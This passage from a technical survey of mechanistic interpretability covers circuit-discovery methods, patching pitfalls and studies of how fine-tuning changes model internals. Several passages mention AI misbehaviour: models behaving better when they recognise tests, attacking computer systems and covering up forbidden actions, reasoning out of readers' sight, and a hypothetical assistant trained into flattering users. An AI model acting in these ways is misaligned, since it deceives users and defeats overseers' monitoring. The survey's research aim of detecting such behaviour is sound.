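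The resulting explanation is that the model finds the two names, detects which one appears twice, and predicts the other. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

To show that one attention head acts through another, a researcher has to patch the connection between them by replacing the first head's contribution only in what the second head reads. The connection may involve only one part of the second head. Zhang and colleagues explain that one part of an attention head determines where it attends and another determines what it copies. The position signal enters the name movers through the part that determines where they attend.

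Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with three measures, which many later papers adopted. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when the components in X run normally and every other component outputs its average value.

- Faithfulness compares F(C) with F(M). The circuit scored 3.10 and the full model 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
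- Completeness requires that removing any set of components K from the circuit has the same effect as removing it from the model, so F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K). If the model has a backup head that the circuit lacks, removing the main head will hurt the circuit more.
- Minimality requires that every component earns its place. For each component v in C, there must be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the result substantially.

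High faithfulness supports only the claim that a circuit is sufficient for the task. A circuit can score well even if the full model also does the task by another route. Completeness is a better test for this, but it is hard to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random subsets gave good results, but a deliberate search for bad ones found large gaps between the circuit and the full model.

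Finding this circuit by hand took a lot of work. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the model and works back from the output, replacing the clean signal at each connection with one from a corrupted prompt. If the replacement increases the divergence between the pruned model's next-token distribution and the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement instead of running the model separately for every connection.

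The threshold determines how large the circuit is, and the order of deletion can affect which connections remain. If two connections carry the same signal, the algorithm can safely delete whichever it reaches first, and the other then looks essential. A connection's absence from the circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements about such scores with statistical tests. One test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Another checks whether anything related to the model's answer remains after the circuit is removed, and a third looks for superfluous connections. They also used looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Circuits deliberately built into small models passed the strict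 tests, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. A circuit that fails a strict test may still preserve far more of the behaviour than a random circuit of the same size, but "the circuit for this task" is usually too strong a description.

None of these tests shows whether fine-tuning created a circuit. To find out, researchers can patch activations between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

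### Circuit probing

In circuit discovery, a researcher starts from a behaviour and looks for the parts of the model that produce it. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) instead starts from a guess about something the model computes along the way, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Its method combines a probe with an intervention.

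Lepori and colleagues freeze the model's weights, attach an on/off switch to each neuron in one attention or MLP block, and train only the switches. The training pushes the block's outputs to point in similar directions when the inputs share a label (two singular subjects, for example) and in different directions when they don't. A penalty for every neuron left on keeps the selection small. They then probe the block with a simple classifier, which is given one output per label and assigns each new output the label of the nearest one. If the classifier does well, they switch off the selected neurons, turn the rest back on, and see what the model can no longer do.

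One test of circuit probing used a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could have learned either to subtract the squares or to multiply the sum by the difference. Circuit probing decoded a² and −b² almost perfectly in the attention block, but a + b and a − b hardly at all, so the network squares first and subtracts afterwards. Ordinary probes and other causal methods gave the same result.

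A second experiment distinguished the methods using inputs that contained three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One task required remainders of *a* and *b*, and the other required remainders of *a* and *c*. A nonlinear probe could decode the irrelevant number in each task, but circuit probing and linear probes couldn't. Removing the neurons for *a* destroyed performance on both tasks. Removing those for *b* destroyed performance on the first task but left some ability on the second, and removing those for *c* had the opposite effect. Deleting linearly decodable information, in the style of amnesic probing, did not reveal this division between the tasks.

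Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their removal test assumes the selected neurons do nothing else, which is unlikely to be entirely true. There is also some risk that the search, like a powerful probe, learns the computation itself instead of finding it in the model, because choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training. Checking that removal damages the right behaviour reduces this risk. For someone inspecting a fine-tuned model, the bigger limitation is that the method can only test a hypothesis someone already has, such as that the assistant computes "the user is uncertain" as a step in producing flattery.

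### The subspace illusion

Patching a whole head or layer is crude, because each one may carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1 and x_A and x_B are activations from prompts A and B, then

x′ = x_B + [(x_A − x_B)·v] v

gives the activation from B the same component along v as the one from A and leaves the rest alone. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds v by training. It adjusts the direction until patching along it produces the outputs that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

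Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't use. The direction combines two others. One varies with the property of interest, but later layers ignore it (it is "disconnected"). The other can affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs (it is "dormant"). Their example is a tiny network that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

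The input reaches the output only through h₃, since h₁ does not affect the output and h₂ is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an actual input of 5. But h₃ still holds the old input of 1, and the extra 4 comes from h₂, which is never active on real inputs.

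They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John, where they tried to switch the signal for the order of the names. They searched, among other places, the MLP at layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream only 768 numbers wide, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on the rest of the model. In the table, a 100% fall in logit difference means the model no longer favours either name on average.

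| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the direction in the MLP had a large effect, though patching the entire layer that contains it had almost none. Most of the effect vanished once they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, and further tests confirmed its role. They don't reject patching along single directions, but consider it less prone to the illusion in the residual stream, where they give an example of it working.

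In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. To show this, they apply the same check to h₃, the real path in the tiny network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the real path.

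However, their arithmetic uses the remainder at its shortened length. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, it moves the output to 5. The same is true of the suspicious direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output and every remainder lies along it. So we can't use this tiny network to tell whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer would make the suspicious direction look like the real one. They say this can't happen so easily in a transformer, because it would require mixing activations from different components.

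The objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the comparable figure in their own work on another model was around 85%. They also point out that the logit difference can fall sharply without a change in behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half. Makelov and colleagues anticipated such objections, arguing that many components share the work in a circuit and that three contributing about 50% each would change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction found this way may not work on any other pair.

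The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether two pathways that normally cancel count as part of how the model works. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that a model would hold such cancelling copies in every MLP layer between two communicating heads, which is roughly what their results would otherwise imply. The dispute matters to anyone studying how a fine-tuned model comes to flatter its users, because a search through thousands of dimensions may well find a direction that causes flattery by a route the model never takes on its own. Two easy precautions are comparing the result with a patch of the whole component and testing it on prompts not used in the search.

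### Finding a fact and editing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) relied on the idea that if patching finds where a model stores something, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with random noise, restored clean activations one place at a time, and found that MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered most. They then changed facts by editing the weights of one such layer.

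Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact by patching helps with editing it. For each fact, they measured how much restoring each layer's activations brought back the right answer and how well an edit to that layer replaced the fact. The two measures were almost unrelated, and edits often worked in layers where patching gave no sign of the fact. The researchers also tried several variants of the editing problem and found a relationship in one that closely resembled the patching set-up. Even there, knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better than the patching results did.

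Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Meng and colleagues' edit adds a rank-1 matrix to a layer's weights, which is nearly equivalent to patching along one direction. Like such a patch, the edit can activate a dormant pathway even if that layer doesn't store the fact.

This means we can't infer where to change a model's behaviour from where the model computes it, and the reverse inference is no more reliable. The restored layers may still carry the fact when the model recalls it. Fine-tuning also edits weights, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter has the same mathematical form as these edits. So a fine-tuned model may acquire a behaviour at a layer that patching the base model would not have identified.

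### One behaviour, several explanations

More than one circuit could pass every test above. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate circuit on logical functions such as "A or B, but not both". A network could compute this as "A or B, and not both A and B", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

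Méloux and colleagues found that the usual criteria did not single out one explanation. Several circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and the computations performed by a single circuit's parts could be interpreted in several ways. When they started from an algorithm and looked for matching activations, different algorithms fitted the same network, and the same algorithm fitted different parts of it.

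These networks are tiny, and a large model that uses the same parts for many tasks might allow fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a model may be good enough. But two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested prompt can give different predictions on a new one. A company worried about untested inputs would have to find such a prompt and run the model on it.

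Under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, a network implements an algorithm if a researcher can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that swapping either has the same effect. DAS restricts the match to linear directions, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that without any restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and write back an activation that yields the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

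They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which can't do the task with Mary and John. Their mappings still perfectly matched an algorithm for it. The result doesn't invalidate linear methods, because a linear mapping can do far less on its own, but it does mean that evidence from them depends on an assumption about how models store information, which interventions alone can't justify. Hewitt and Liang's random-tag experiment showed the same problem in probes, since a probe with enough capacity learned the task itself. An untrained network is a useful control for both probes and interventions.

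### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why its interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, one of the three researchers who described the subspace illusion, co-wrote the post. He and his colleagues had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Most techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many steps of tool use. Circuit analysis usually explains a much simpler case, the prediction of a single next token on prompts built from a template. The post also lists self-repair as an obstacle because it keeps researchers from getting clean information from interventions.

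Another obstacle is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that much of the classic evidence for superposition had more ordinary causes. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model. He reports that modern changes to the architecture made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. He calls his argument a working hypothesis. If he is right, circuits will be easier to read, but readable parts alone don't determine which of several circuits is the right one.

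Google DeepMind still studies model internals and doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. It counts interpreting what models learned during fine-tuning among the field's partial successes. Its main example of useful work is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and knew very little about how the model used it. Google DeepMind also recommends using probes as low-compute monitors, and wants researchers to judge their methods by success on concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

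Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long worked towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with disappointment. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to investigate why.

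The team therefore uses activations to look for misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

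## Circuit studies of models before and after fine-tuning

Two studies published in early 2024 compared models' internal mechanisms before and after fine-tuning, and both concluded that fine-tuning leaves the existing mechanisms mostly in place. Later work has complicated both results.

### Keeping track of boxes

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models seven-box puzzles such as "The coin is in Box R, the lamp is in Box K, … Box R contains the". The correct next word is "coin", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The object comes before the label in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't succeed just by finding the earlier mention of Box R and copying what follows.

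"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it, using puzzles about which box holds which object. Vicuna was fine-tuned on users' conversations and Goat on arithmetic problems. FLoat, a version of Goat made for the study, was trained on the same arithmetic problems without LoRA. Both arithmetic models did much better than Llama on the puzzles, although their training problems contained no boxes, so the improvement was a side effect.

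Working backwards from Llama's output, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads (they left all the MLPs running). It works in four steps:

1. Five heads at the first mention of the box in question gather information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty heads at the label in the question pick up where in the list the right object stands.
3. Seven heads carry this position to the last token.
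4. Forty "value fetcher" heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it.

Patching between prompts with different box labels and objects provides evidence that the position heads carry a position, not a label or an object. Suppose the correct answer to one prompt is the first object in its list, and the correct answer to another is the third. Copying the position heads' activations from the second run into the first makes the model output the third object in the first prompt's list.

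They then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing every other head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 88% |

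Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at best. The circuit's heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning, which left open why Goat and FLoat did better. To find out, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the same prompt through Llama and a fine-tuned model, then copied a head's output from the fine-tuned model into the same head in Llama. This works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, which was not guaranteed. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also raised it substantially. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

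That conclusion is well supported, but the experiment is weaker evidence about which step improved. The value fetchers come last, so their outputs in Goat already reflect any improvement in the earlier steps, and copying those outputs into Llama copies the effects of that improvement too. Copying the heads' weights instead would have separated improvement in the value fetchers from improvement in the earlier steps.

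It is also unclear how much fine-tuning added. When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit in Goat itself, they found 175 heads, including 54 of Llama's 72, and took this to mean that fine-tuning had inserted new components. But path patching only ranks heads, so they had to choose how many to start from. They chose 90 in Llama and 200 in Goat, which may account for some of the growth. And when they ran Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama, accuracy was 77%, compared with 66% for all of Llama. Many of the "new" heads must therefore have been useful already, while other heads in Llama were lowering its accuracy. Fine-tuning may have worked partly by suppressing those other heads.

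### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a model trained to stop doing something. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

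where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen base model, and β controls how closely the first stays to the second. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Before fine-tuning the model, Lee and colleagues had looked for the source of its toxicity. Each MLP neuron adds φ(k·x)v to the residual stream x, where k is the vector it uses to detect its pattern, v is the vector it writes, and φ is a nonlinear function. They trained a linear probe for toxicity and selected the 128 neurons whose v vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults, and subtracting just one of them from the last layer cut the toxicity score to 0.305.

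DPO barely changed these neurons, and every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But the neurons fired less, because many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset δ in the residual stream. For example, if k·x was 2 and k·δ is −3, the neuron now receives −1, and its activation drops from about 1.95 to −0.16 although k and v are the same as before. Most of the weight changes pointed away from the offset, but they could still contribute to it because neurons that are inactive on a prompt have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of whatever they write.

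So the model could still produce toxic text, and Lee and colleagues restored the original level of toxicity with a small edit to its weights. They suspect that the changes were so small and widespread because preference training penalises departures from the base model. They contrast their result with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty and which added "wrappers" in late layers in experiments on synthetic tasks. If the company trained its flattering assistant further, the flattery might stop but the means of producing it might remain intact.

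In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later re-analysed DPO's effect to measure how much of the improvement passes through the toxic neurons. They repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, then set chosen neurons in the base model to their average activation after DPO, a form of cross-model patching. They first patched the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, and then every neuron whose change had reduced the model's movement in the toxic direction. The last two columns show the share of DPO's effect that each patch reproduced.

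| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain about a quarter of the effect in the model that Lee and colleagues studied, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Their account of a widespread offset still holds, but the offset can't work mainly by suppressing those neurons. Most of it probably acts on the output directly.

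The result in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because it involves more than half the MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues sort neurons into four groups, according to whether each one writes towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. Together the groups contain 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, selected because they had changed in a way that reduces toxicity. The rest changed in the opposite way, which is probably why leaving them out sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did. A set of neurons this large is hardly a circuit. The explanation also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried several directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could count as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the neurons no longer sorted consistently into the four groups.

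Both toxicity studies support the view that preference training masked the behaviour without removing it. But the later study casts doubt on the idea that a developer could find this masking by watching a few well-chosen neurons.

### New connections between old components

Llama could already track boxes and GPT-2 could already write politely before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is often meant to teach a model something it does badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of arithmetic for that reason in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences and from 18.3% to 80.5% on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300.

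They looked for circuits in the base model and at ten checkpoints during LoRA training, using a fast approximation to patching called EAP-IG. It scores each connection between two components as

score = |(e′ − e)·g|

where e is the activation on the clean prompt, e′ is the activation on a corrupted one, and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over several points between the two. The circuit is the 5% of connections with the highest scores. To measure how fast circuits change, Wang and colleagues count the connections that enter or leave between one checkpoint and the next, divide by the number in the first circuit, and average over all the steps. They do the same for components (attention heads and MLPs).

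Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components, mostly in the middle layers. The general pattern held for full fine-tuning, two other lightweight training methods and two larger models. Wang and colleagues say this contradicts Prakash and colleagues, and also *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a study of fine-tuning GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They say that in both studies fine-tuning mainly added components to a circuit. They think this is because the models could already do those tasks (GPT-2 was right about 98% of the time), so training only had to improve the existing circuit.

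The changed connections seem to matter for learning. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers where connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the extra rank. But they had to fine-tune the model once beforehand to identify the layers that had changed most.

### Why the results differ

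Wang and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. Both found that most components stayed the same, and Prakash and colleagues never measured how much the connections changed. Their main test kept 72 heads running with every connection among them intact, so a model that had rewired those heads could still have passed.

Wang and colleagues' counting method also favours their result. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections ranks in the top 5%, so it can exchange nearly all of its connections and still count as unchanged. A connection that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends up where it began. One would therefore expect some excess of changed connections over changed components even if fine-tuning did nothing interesting.

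We can only tell how much of the change reflects learning if we know how much circuits change anyway. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four simple tasks as Pythia models were pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover (a head that copies the right name in the Mary and John task) after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the algorithm for that task contributed to the output, and found that these contributions stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

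This evidence comes from pretraining, on simple tasks and in one family of models, so applying it to fine-tuning is an inference. But it suggests that a model's parts can change while its algorithm stays the same, so a count of changed parts is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a new method. Prakash and colleagues tested what the heads did, which is better evidence of whether the method changed than anything in the arithmetic study.

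*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared many of their top 5% of connections. This overlap was only slightly smaller than the baseline overlap between the circuits for low and high anchors within one model, so by this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit little more than switching between low and high anchors did.

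The base model's ability probably matters too, though it also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found circuits in the base model that reproduced its behaviour with at least 70% faithfulness, which they take as a sign that the circuits are sound. But a faithful circuit in a model that gets 18% of its sums right mostly reproduces wrong answers. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits generally not meaningful when they come from checkpoints where the model does the task badly. If the base model had no working method for addition, the circuit that fine-tuning "rewired" may have been doing something other than addition.

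The two studies also differ in that Wang and colleagues trained directly on the tasks they analysed, while Prakash and colleagues analysed a side effect of training. Arithmetic training may well have built new arithmetic circuits in Goat, but nobody looked for them. Because the task, the base model's ability, the training data and the method all differ between the studies, the published results can't show which matters most. A fairer test would fine-tune one model on tasks it initially does well, moderately well and badly, and apply the same tests of function to each. Wang and colleagues come close with their addition tasks, where the base model's accuracy falls from 46.9% for numbers up to 100 to 9.9% for numbers up to 500, but they don't analyse whether the amount of rewiring depends on that accuracy.

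Whether fine-tuning makes circuits larger or smaller is unsettled. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads before fine-tuning and 175 after. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on short-answer tasks roughly halved the circuits found by an EAP-IG search. This is the fairer comparison of size because the search used the same stopping rule before and after training, but it counts connections, whereas the earlier study counted heads.

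Some researchers avoid the problem by not looking for circuits. *TuCo* (2025) treats a fine-tuned model as its old circuits plus some new ones. To isolate fine-tuning's contribution at each layer, it gives the base and fine-tuned versions of the layer the same input and subtracts one output from the other. This yields a numerical measure of fine-tuning's contribution to any single response. But the subtraction works equally well whether fine-tuning added new circuits or altered the old ones, so it can't show which happened.

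### Locating a mechanism before training creates it

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that a base model's circuits are a misleading guide to which weights to train for a new task, because the mechanism for that task doesn't exist yet. Developers could find the relevant circuit and train just its weights if fine-tuning only strengthened existing circuits. Chen and colleagues try to estimate which weights will matter after fine-tuning.

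Their method isn't a prediction from the old weights alone. It begins with a trial run on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, which moves the weights θ by a small step Δθ. Let E(θ) be a component's importance as estimated by patching, and S(θ) the gradient of that importance with respect to the weights. If full training went K times as far in the same direction, the importance afterwards would be about

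E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)]·KΔθ

The estimate is the starting value plus the average slope times the distance. Suppose a component's importance starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 per step at first and 0.04 per step by step 20. The estimate is then 0.1 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.7, so a component that looks unimportant in the base model could move near the top of the ranking. Since nobody knows K in advance, Chen and colleagues average the results over ten values of K.

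They then trained only the top 20% of weights in Mistral-7B, selected in different ways:

| How they selected the weights | Arithmetic | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (trained all weights) | 15.7% | 69.3% |
| At random | 43.8% | 88.3% |
| Importance in the base model | 55.8% | 87.5% |
| Importance after the trial run | 87.2% | 92.8% |
| Extrapolated importance | 98.8% | 98.5% |

On logic, the base model's ranking did no better than chance. On arithmetic it helped somewhat, but the trial run helped far more, and extrapolation added another 11.6 points. Extrapolation's advantage grew as the problems got longer. This fits the idea that the base model's circuits become less informative the further training has to move the weights.

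The size of these gains may be overstated. Training all the weights reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, while Wang and colleagues got between 63.6% and 100% by training all the weights of a much smaller model. Their problems were different, but the gap suggests that the shared training settings may have suited some strategies much better than others. Good accuracy is also only indirect evidence that the method found the right mechanism, because a fact can be edited successfully in a layer where patching finds no sign of it. Chen and colleagues did compare their top 50 components with those of a fully fine-tuned model while varying the size of the trial run, but only on the task with Mary and John.

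Most of the tasks studied have single-token answers, and researchers must specify a task before the search can begin. A company could use the method to estimate where its assistant would learn to flatter users, but only if the company already suspected that training on its customer conversations would lead to flattery.

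## Experiments on small models whose abilities are known in advance

It is hard to tell what fine-tuning changed in a model without knowing exactly what the model could do beforehand. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore fine-tuned small models whose abilities they had built in. They concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves an old ability in place and adds a small "wrapper" that changes what the model does with it. The box-tracking study suggests the same about Llama, whose mechanism nobody had designed.

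### Compiling a program into a transformer

Some of these models came from a compiler. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes one that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programming language has two main kinds of operation. One works on each token separately and becomes an MLP. The other, which selects tokens by some rule and averages a value over them, becomes an attention head.

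One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "xacx", the compiled model does this:

1. An MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks over the current and earlier tokens, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fractions. Each variable has its own dimensions, so anyone who knows the layout can read the computation off the activations.

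Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from the weights of other models into which they had been compiled. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. However, ordinary trained networks are much messier than compiled models, in which most weights are zero.

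### Grading circuit discovery against a known answer

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers that have known circuits but more realistic weights. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network, then trained the network to satisfy causal abstraction, so that swapping a component's activation had the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program. They also penalised the network whenever swapping an unassigned component's activation changed the network's output. Without this penalty, unassigned components contributed to the computation.

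Gupta and colleagues then tested five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, did well, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP, a cruder gradient method, did poorly. Its poor result may be partly an artefact of training, which left these networks with very small gradients.

The ranking looks quite different on GPT-2. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six methods on the task with Mary and John and compared the resulting circuits with the one researchers had found by hand. ACDC found only 13% of the attention heads in the hand-found circuit, and its own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.04. EAP found 60% of those heads, with a faithfulness of 0.88. CDT found none of them, although its circuit had a perfect faithfulness of 1.00.

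That comparison used only one run of each method, and its faithfulness test set all components outside the circuit to zero, a practice Gupta and colleagues consider unreliable. The hand-built circuit is also an imperfect reference, since it failed some of its own completeness tests. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports that no single combination of method and metric recovers all of it. Gupta and colleagues present their benchmark as a minimum standard because a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones, but passing it is clearly not enough to show that a method will.

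### A model that counts the wrong letter

Jain and colleagues needed a definition of an ability that a model might have without displaying it. They split each input into a part x_i that specifies the task and a part x_d that holds the text to work on. A model M has the capability f if, for every input that calls for that task, there is some layer l where

Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

Here Read_l is a linear readout of the activations at layer l. A model can therefore "have" the ability to count a's while giving wrong answers, as long as a linear readout at some layer gives the right count.

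Fine-tuning may then put a new function g on top of the old function f. The old ability is strongly relevant to the new task if g(f(x_d)) is right for every input in that task, and weakly relevant if it is right only on the fine-tuning examples because of some coincidence in them. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when they can find specific components that seem to implement it. They often found such components in the weakly relevant case.

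Suppose a compiled model counts a's, and a researcher fine-tunes it to count b's. By accident, every training text has exactly two more b's than a's, so the model can get every training example right by counting the a's and adding 2. Here f is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 2. If the model learns this shortcut, it will answer 5 for a new text with 3 a's and 7 b's, although the correct answer is 7.

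When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a compiled model on data with such a link, at a learning rate of 10⁻², it scored 98.3% on new texts where the link held and 0.2% on texts where it didn't. When the link held in only 80% of the training texts, accuracy on unlinked texts rose to 97.0%, so at this learning rate a minority of counterexamples was enough to make the model count b's. With the same mixture and a learning rate of 10⁻³, accuracy on unlinked texts was 0.7%.

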